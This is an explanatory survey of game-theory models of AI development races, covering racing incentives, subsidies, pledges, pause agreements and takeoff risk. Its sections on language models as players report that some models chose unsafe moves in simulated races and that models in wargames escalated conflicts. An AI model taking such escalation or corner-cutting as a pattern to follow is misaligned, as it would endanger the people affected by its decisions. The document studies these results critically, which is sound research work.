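The certain disaster between tied teams depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

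e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here the base e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's decisiveness. A developer with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the developer with the higher score always wins and, as in the 2013 game, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e), where e is enmity.

The equilibrium with public information usually has no simple formula, but it does for two equally capable states. At a tie, cutting safety by a small ε raises a state's chance of winning by ε·m/4, and winning is worth e·s more than losing. The cost is again an added risk of ε in half of all cases. Setting e·s·m/4 equal to 1/2 gives

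s = min(1, 2/(e·m))

With enmity of 0.9, tied states are fully safe up to a decisiveness (m) of about 2.2, but their safety falls to 0.56 at m = 4 and 0.22 at m = 10. A close race is therefore dangerous only if small differences in speed are likely to decide it.

Luck also changes the result about information. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. As decisiveness falls, close rivals who know each other's capability soon become more careful, because cutting safety now gains them little. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. At these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases, so the difference must nearly disappear again as m grows without limit. Public information is therefore more dangerous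 only under particular combinations of enmity, capability and decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials could forecast the remaining work much more accurately, and spending soon rose steeply.

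Disclosure could help a state that wrongly believes it is far behind. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed him. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented this race. But they also argue that the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified the space race by revealing how close the rivals were. These examples are weak evidence for the model because they mainly show governments speeding up and don't measure whether that made an accident more likely.

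Disclosure can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning both sides prefer to keep it even if no one enforces it. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the leader has reason to offer such a deal only if the laggard is not too close behind.

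The original game also counts only the winner's safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues test a version in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example through a failed test. Each state then bears the full slowdown from its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer precautions. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both states' precautions count equally, they choose half as much safety as when only the winner's counts (unless full safety is optimal).

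A lagging developer may also prefer to wait. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to learn from a rival's experience.

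### When safety costs less speed

In the 2013 game, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by k units, the laggard must cut its safety by Δ/k to overcome a lead of Δ, and the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/(k·e), up to 1. Halving k therefore has the same effect as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity e of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60 to 20 percent. If safety research doesn't slow development, or even speeds it up, every team chooses full safety.

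Jensen and colleagues treat this trade-off as a question of how developers spend computing power. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), which determine its performance p and safety s:

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The variable s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β describe how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and A and B describe how productive the developer is. If θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe, and if it is negative, better performance also improves safety. The equations don't include the reverse effect, in which spending on safety improves performance.

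Making compute more expensive for two identical developers increases safety only if

θ > α/β

To see why, suppose that both developers double their compute and divide it as before. This multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ). Let α and β both be 0.5, and let the initial chance of avoiding a disaster be 80 percent. If θ is 0, doubling compute raises the chance to 85 percent. If θ is 2, it lowers the chance to 74 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. In that case, a higher price for compute helps because it reduces the danger from performance more than it reduces the protection from safety work.

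Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence from language-model benchmarks that safety improves with compute. But nobody has measured θ for the kind of disaster in the model, so it is unclear whether making compute more expensive would help or hurt.

Subsidies have less predictable effects. Giving one developer a large enough discount can bring the risk as close to zero as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend heavily on safety. A small discount can increase the risk. The large-discount result assumes that the prize is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the subsidised developer has a reason to keep improving performance even when its rivals cannot compete.

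With a moderate subsidy, the choice of recipient matters:

- If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than subsidising its rival as long as θ is above −1. A wider lead relieves the pressure on the likely winner.
- If every developer can cause a disaster, this holds only when θ is high enough. At low values, a wider gap mainly pushes the weaker developer to cut safety.
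- If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the more worried developer. When their beliefs are closer, this can be the wrong choice.

When developers instead differ in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often safer to subsidise the *less* worried one. The more worried developer won't cut safety much to catch up, and the less worried one can take more precautions once it is comfortably ahead. Even in a fairly simple model, then, helping the more responsible developer does not reliably reduce the risk.

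Jensen and colleagues based these claims on patterns that held in every case when they solved the game on a computer for a finite set of parameter values. They did not prove the claims, so an exception could exist between the tested values.

### Repeated contact and trust

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that rivals in a static game cannot observe each other and coordinate over time. Later models drop this restriction, for example by letting populations of developers imitate successful strategies or letting capability grow during the race. Askell and colleagues use a simpler game in which two companies either cooperate by developing responsibly or defect by cutting corners.

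Let *a* be a company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust (*p*), *a*, and *b* rise and as *c* and *d* fall. For example, liability for accidents lowers *c*, and customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*.

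In the 2013 game, suppose that two equally capable teams have enmity of 1 and can choose only full safety or a safety level of 0.85. If both choose full safety, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If only one cuts safety, it is sure to win and gets 0.85, while its rival gets 0. If both cut safety, each gets 0.425. Each team does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the rival to be careful does not remove the incentive to cut safety in a single race.

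Repeating the race can sustain cooperation. Suppose the teams compete in a series of such races, and both will cut safety in every later race if either does so once. Cutting safety then raises a team's payoff by 0.35 in the current race and lowers it by 0.075 in each later one. Cooperating is the better choice if each race counts at least 82 percent as much as the one before it. If a disaster would also end all later races, 62 percent is enough, because cutting safety now also risks losing the payoffs from those races.

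Cooperation only works if each side can tell whether the other has cut corners. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation comes in degrees and that companies may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. Industry bodies can help them check. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can back the institute with sanctions.

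*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops a different assumption of the 2013 game, that a disaster is never worse than a rival's safe win. It gives disaster a cost C, which can be much larger than the value of a safe win, set at 1. Two states choose whether to race, with a 15 percent risk of disaster, or to pause.

With this cost added to the example of two equal teams, a team that cuts safety while its rival is careful gets 0.85 − 0.15C, which is worse than the 0.5 from mutual caution once C is above about 2.3. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium even in a single race. Mutual racing remains one too, because a team that is careful alone loses the race and still faces the same risk of catastrophe. A team's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If C is 5, it should be careful if it thinks that probability is above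 52 percent. If C is 10, the threshold falls to 27 percent.

Roussel and colleagues also find cases where the leader pauses and the laggard still races, and cases where pausing is best for each state whatever the other does. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing rational in more cases, much as low decisiveness favours caution in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. But Roussel and colleagues take their 15 percent figure from surveys of AI researchers about catastrophic outcomes in general, not from evidence about how much risk racing adds. They also assume that a pause makes development completely safe.

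The scope for cooperation also depends on the speed of takeoff. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single race than a series of them. Rivals would then have fewer chances to build trust, and the threat of retaliation in a later race would be a weaker deterrent.

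## Simulated populations of competing developers

The states in Roussel and colleagues' game choose by comparing what each option would bring them. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require such foresight. Each member of a population follows a fixed strategy, such as always skipping safety checks, and plays against the others. Now and then, one member compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the other's strategy if that payoff is higher. More successful strategies therefore spread, even if no member understands why they succeed. Members also occasionally try a strategy at random, so one that has died out can return. The modeller calculates how much of the time the population follows each strategy in the long run.

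### A race of 100 rounds

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts applied this method to AI in *To regulate or not*. A developer that follows safety procedures needs W rounds to finish the race, while one that ignores them works s times as fast and needs W/s. In each round, two rivals share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays a cost c. The first to finish wins a prize B, or the two split it if they tie. An unsafe developer loses everything in a disaster with probability p.

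In the main example, W is 100, s is 1.5, b is 4, c is 1 and B is 10,000. Suppose p is 0.6 and nobody detects unsafe work, although the model allows for detection. If both developers are safe, each earns 2 − 1 = 1 per round from the market, plus 50 from half the prize spread over 100 rounds, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 per round from the market and wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth another 150 per round. It keeps these gains with probability 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 152.4, or about 61.

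| Payoff per round | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe developer | 61 | 30.8 |

Unsafe conduct pays more against either kind of rival, but a population of unsafe developers earns 30.8 each instead of 51.

A developer copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earned and β is how strongly developers respond to payoffs. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, unsafe developers earn about 20 more on average. If β is 0.1, a safe developer comparing itself with an unsafe one at this average gap has an 88 percent chance of switching, while an unsafe developer comparing itself with a safe one has a 12 percent chance.

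### Where regulation would help

For short races with a large prize, the model has three zones, which depend on the risk of disaster. The percentages below are for s = 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | What spreads | What pays developers more if all do it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − 1/s (33%) | unsafe conduct | unsafe conduct |
| Between the two thresholds | unsafe conduct | safe conduct |
| Above 1 − 1/(3s) (78%) | safe conduct | safe conduct |

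Regulation in favour of safety helps only in the middle zone. When the risk is below 33 percent, it would suppress useful speed. At a risk of 20 percent, for example, each developer earns 61.6 if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe.

In the upper part of the middle zone, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but imitation still tends to lead developers away from it. At a risk of 70 percent, an unsafe developer earns only 46 against a safe rival, so two safe developers have no reason to change. Against an unsafe rival, however, an unsafe developer earns 23 and a safe one earns almost nothing, so unsafe conduct earns more on average in an evenly mixed population. Larger races widen the middle zone because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from everyone else. With five developers, the zone's upper boundary rises from 78 to 94 percent.

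"Useful speed" here means a higher average payoff for developers, so the case against regulation depends on who bears the harm. At a risk of 20 percent, each developer gains 10.6 per round when all of them act unsafely. This gain would be cancelled if a disaster also harmed outsiders about 70 percent as much as it harms the developer. The model's extension to shared disasters leaves out harm to outsiders and adds only harm to safe rivals. That added harm hardly matters in a short race, because a safe developer who loses to an unsafe one has little left to lose.

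If the race instead takes a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's payoff, and developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move can displace unsafe ones. When unsafe conduct goes undetected, this happens at risks above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, however, developers would get higher payoffs if all of them were unsafe. *To regulate or not* concludes that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

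That conclusion partly depends on an inconsistency in the payoffs. A conditional developer facing an unsafe rival also acts unsafely in every round after the first, yet the payoff formula assigns it no risk of disaster. If it faced the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 percent and, without detection, there would be no case for encouraging risk.

### Sanctions, pledges and networks

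Developers might also penalise each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added safe developers who slow down an unsafe rival but lose some of their own speed. Suppose a sanction cuts the rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The safe developer then wins the race, so safe conduct spreads. But it also spreads at low risk, where unsafe conduct would be preferable in the model. If the sanction reduces the punisher's speed by a full unit, the punisher stops and the unsafe rival still finishes. Rewards that speed up other safe developers can also promote safety, and in several scenarios they avoid suppressing useful risk-taking.

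A regulator could avoid over-regulation by sanctioning only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let developers decide whether to make a mutual pledge. Only those who break a pledge face sanctions, either from their partner or from an institution. The population has five strategies:

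- pledge, keep the pledge and punish a partner who breaks it;
- pledge and keep the pledge, but never punish;
- pledge and break the pledge;
- refuse to pledge and work safely anyway;
- refuse to pledge and work unsafely.

Developers who openly refuse to pledge and work unsafely dominate at low risk, because sanctions apply only to those who pledged. At intermediate risk, developers who pledge and punish those who break the pledge dominate. Refusing brings no advantage over them, because they also work unsafely when a partner won't pledge. At high risk, developers who refuse to pledge but work safely dominate. Pledge-breakers can survive if punishment greatly reduces the punisher's payoff or barely reduces their own. The scheme therefore works without an estimate of the risk, but it still needs a way to detect broken pledges. It also leaves developers who openly refuse to pledge free to harm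 outsiders, and the payoffs don't count that harm.

In these models any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts competition to neighbours in a network, using agent-based simulations, which track each developer separately. The populations had 100 to 1,024 developers, who were either always safe or always unsafe. Arranging them on a square grid with four or eight neighbours each made almost no difference. Networks with a few highly connected hubs reduced unsafe conduct at almost all parameter values, especially if a developer's neighbours also tended to compete with each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by targeting a few developers. The simulations assume a pattern of competition and influence among AI developers, and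 the result depends on how well the real pattern matches it.

The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* still lists as open questions how users' trust affects risky races and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

### People playing the same race

The 2026 experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* used the same market payoffs with human players. Pairs of participants played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The winner received a prize of 100 but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

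An evolutionary model of this game with strong imitation predicts unsafe moves 98 percent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 2 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. The participants behaved almost identically at these two levels, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis that they would choose more safely when the risk was higher. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

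The model can match the observed pattern if β falls from 2 to 0.01 and players experiment at random more often. At that β, a player has only a 55 percent chance of copying a strategy that earned 20 points more. The fit therefore relies on players responding weakly to payoffs, and it covers only three risk levels.

The best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. If two players were level and had both just played safe, a switch to unsafe by the rival would raise the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. The effect of falling behind is less certain. It is statistically significant when the analysis includes each person's first move (p = 0.048) but not when it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. All these analyses were exploratory.

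### Language models as developers

Language models can play the same game without a modeller choosing their strategies in advance. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 player histories from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment. Each model received the rules, the risk level, the current positions and the previous moves, then chose a safe or unsafe move. A separate program calculated the results.

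| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The choice of model can therefore change a simulated race from mostly safe to mostly unsafe. Players with similar averages can also behave differently. A clustering program found 11 common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three of them. Claude Opus 5's play changed sharply with risk, from nearly all unsafe moves at the lowest level to nearly none at the highest.

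The prompt matters at least as much. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The description could also reverse the apparent effect of race position. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves more often when trailing if the prompt had no such sentence, but more often when leading if the executive was described as bold. The second pattern may arise simply because frequent unsafe moves put a player in the lead.

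Some models may not follow the game at all. In an audit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The audit also presented the same game through different stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". The story changed the rate of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points, but only when P meant safe. This comparison is flawed because the meaning of the letters changed along with the repetition number, but a player who understood the game would have no reason to respond to either change.

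### Companies, states and wargames

Other simulations give language models richer roles. In one open-source project, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play their own developer. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a competitor's influence. Panels of three language models check the proposed actions, score the companies and update the values of the American and Chinese governments.

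The simulation's developers ran dozens of three-turn games. A simulated breakthrough in alignment encouraged openness, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to gather resources. Companies could always message each other, and runs in which they did had higher "prosperity" scores. But the developers had not yet tested whether these differences were statistically significant. The scoring formula also strongly affected play. Companies bought more computing power when it gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to alignment. The judges came from the same model families as three of the four players, so a shared bias could affect both the moves and the scores.

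Wargames raise the same problem with states as players. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional nations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models they tested escalated conflicts, and that arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes another project, WarAgent, which replayed the First and Second World Wars with language models. Escalation across five models is better evidence of a shared tendency than repeated runs of one model would be, but governments may act differently from language models in these scenarios.

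Language-model simulations are much easier to repeat than exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which people play AI companies and governments. A facilitator cannot return the same people to an earlier turn with no memory of what followed. Pham and colleagues did this with a language model, running 1,536 replays of saved positions to separate the direct effect of a prompt from its effect on later rounds. More runs give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one prompt, but they would not make GPT-5-nano's 17 percent a better estimate of how often a real company would skip its safety checks.

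## Games that join racing to a takeoff

In most of the race games above, capability is fixed at the start or grows by steady steps. During a takeoff, better AI speeds up work on its successor, so the risk from each month of development changes during the race. The economist Li Gan has built two games on the same small takeoff model, one between companies and one between countries. Other recent games leave out most of the takeoff but give rivals more ways to respond to each other.

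### Two sources of danger

Gan's takeoff runs from the automated coder to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. A company divides its computing power between customers (45 percent), capability research (50 percent) and safety research (5 percent). Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it does. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 according to

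dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x · K)

Here K is computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F. Because of the square root, quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. Productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff, so a company at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and about three months for the second half.

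The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet:

[h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

The first term is the danger of using a model of capability F, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, which adds up with each step in capability. S is safety knowledge, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both dangers by 64 percent at every later level of capability.

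Gan sets the total chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75 percent, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan treats this as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent. Gan also assumes that the two dangers contribute equally. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

Going slower lets a company learn more about safety before it reaches each level, but also keeps it at that level for longer. Without safety learning, going slower would only lengthen the time at each level, and neither racing companies nor a coordinated industry would do it. The case for slowing down therefore depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power.

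The length T of the takeoff in months, for a constant research share of x percent, follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) · (2^1.5 − 1)

Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only 22. At 0.06 percent it still takes only 69 months, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time.

### Why three companies race

In the first game, three companies each choose one research share for the whole takeoff. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one company wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value, and the three split the rest equally. Arriving earlier improves a company's chances of winning the prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

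Suppose one company considers taking a month longer. The delay costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff through discounting, since later profits are worth less, and 2.5 percent through a lower chance of the prize. Against this total of 2.75 percent it sets the reduction in hazard. But its delay makes only its own systems safer, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if the same delay by all three companies would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percent. (One percent here means 0.01 off the cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 at full speed.) For N companies this hurdle is

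N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the contest, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

If a common rule slows every company equally, no company's chance of the prize changes and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so the hurdle falls from 8.3 percent to 0.25 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the original hurdle, the harm that each company's speed does to the others for 0.5, and the contest over the prize for 7.5. Each further month of delay removes less hazard than the one before, so a lower hurdle leads to a slower takeoff.

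| Situation | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts the harm to the others | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan did not measure the contest, which seems to explain almost everything. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then chose the κ that produces this share. That assumption fixed the total, and the 7.5 percent is what remains after subtracting the other two components.

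The contest's importance also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the result under the common rule. If companies already count the harm to each other, removing the contest covers only 39 percent of that distance. The two forces multiply each other because a company that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

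With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, that average falls to 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the model can explain why companies put half of their computing power into research even without a contest, because the danger is too small to hold them back. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. Someone who shares the researchers' view would therefore have little reason to think the contest explains how much computing power goes into research.

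A faster takeoff makes restraint less attractive because the same total danger falls in fewer months, so each month at a dangerous level carries more risk. If takeoff takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ reproduces the 50 percent share. With κ unchanged, companies raise research to 95 percent, the most they can do without cutting safety work.

The risk also rises with the number of companies. Two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five put in the maximum of 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. Each added company in Gan's model brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool of resources. If each added company also brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as companies join, but total risk still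 rises in every case Gan calculated.

Immediate publication of all capability findings would slow the race as much as a common rule, because no company could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard that its research adds to the shared frontier. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Restraint by a single company has much less effect. If one of the three slows to 0.06 percent, the others slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

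Gan used Anthropic's Claude to work out and check the algebra, program the simulations and edit the text, and reports having checked all of its output. Readers can easily vary the inputs by running the model in a web browser, but this does not independently check the derivation. Recalculating the hurdles and takeoff lengths by hand gives the published figures, but calculating the catastrophe probabilities requires the code.

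### The White House Accord in the model

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the speed of development.

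Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. None of the four measures changes the discount rate, the number of companies or the reward for arriving first, so the hurdle stays the same. Turning the measures into law would make them binding but would not change the hurdle either.

The audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. If they raised the safety share at every company from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but companies would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. If the audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but companies would speed up and raise it to 66 percent.

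These figures show how faster development can offset a safety measure, but they don't predict what the accord will do. Gan does not model how well the audits work or how much they might slow a company by holding up a release. The companies' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers, so a company free to choose its safety share would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research. Gan therefore has to set the safety share by assumption.

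A common rule on speed would be harder to adopt than the accord, because companies that agree to slow down together may violate competition law. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

### Pausing against a foreign rival

A rule for one country's companies does not bind companies abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind. This follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which is called diffusion. Its research is about 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

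If the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. For a gap G, a diffusion rate δ and a constant research speed a, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If the follower at first gains four times as much from diffusion as from its own research, a six-month lead lasts about twelve months after the leader stops. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests. But even if the leader kept a research share of 0.06 percent, the best common rule without a foreign rival, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months.

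Some domestic safety rules would increase the danger. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, so the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous.

A pause by both countries avoids this problem. If safety research continues during a 24-month mutual pause, the global chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 7 percent. But Gan assumes that all danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until its own takeoff is complete, the same pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

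Each country would still gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it pauses while the other cheats. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is no longer better than pausing once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

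If inspectors make an average of m findings a month, they discover a secret programme within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The window w is the time until the follower catches up, less any time that the leader needs to restart. A shorter window requires more monitoring, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, which is its gain from pausing together. At the start, the window is 12 months and sufficient monitoring lowers each payoff by 0.86. The reduction reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

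The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because the pause freezes capability but not the supply of chips. A country that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs less time to catch up. The follower needs 8.6 months if it starts 12 months into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts 24 months in. The agreement is therefore sustainable only until month 18.9, although the gap in capability has not changed.

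| Change to the main example | Agreement sustainable until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the last date that the game covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never sustainable |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never sustainable |
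| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

For comparison, Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years from 2035. Nobody has estimated the payoffs or monitoring costs in Gan's example, so we don't know in which month a real agreement would fail. The finding that the window shrinks is more secure, because it holds in every variant Gan tested. Limiting the growth of computing power during a pause should therefore make the agreement last longer.

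The payoffs are based on milder risks than those in the takeoff model, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80 percent in the takeoff model. If Gan uses the 80 percent figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart does not work as a deterrent. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. The agreement is then sustainable from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

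The cheating also might not succeed. The game counts the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In the underlying takeoff model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first. Cheating is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance militarily. Even where the agreement is sustainable, both countries racing is still an equilibrium.

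### Racing towards a moving safety threshold

In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms set their speeds anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change them at any moment. The safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. AI does not speed up its own development in this model, although profits compound as capability grows.

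If the hazard above the safe level is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The lower threshold is the extra profit growth the firms get if both race instead of staying at the safe level. If the hazard is below it, racing is worth the risk for both. A firm whose rival will race anyway gives up growth from its own capability by slowing down, so it slows down only if the hazard is above the upper threshold. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then gains the firms little over the safe pace.

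When restraint is an equilibrium, a leader near the safe level slows down and lets its rival catch up. The two then advance together at the safe pace. But if safety is more than a certain distance behind, both firms race under the same strategy, because waiting for safety would mean too much lost growth and too many months at risk.

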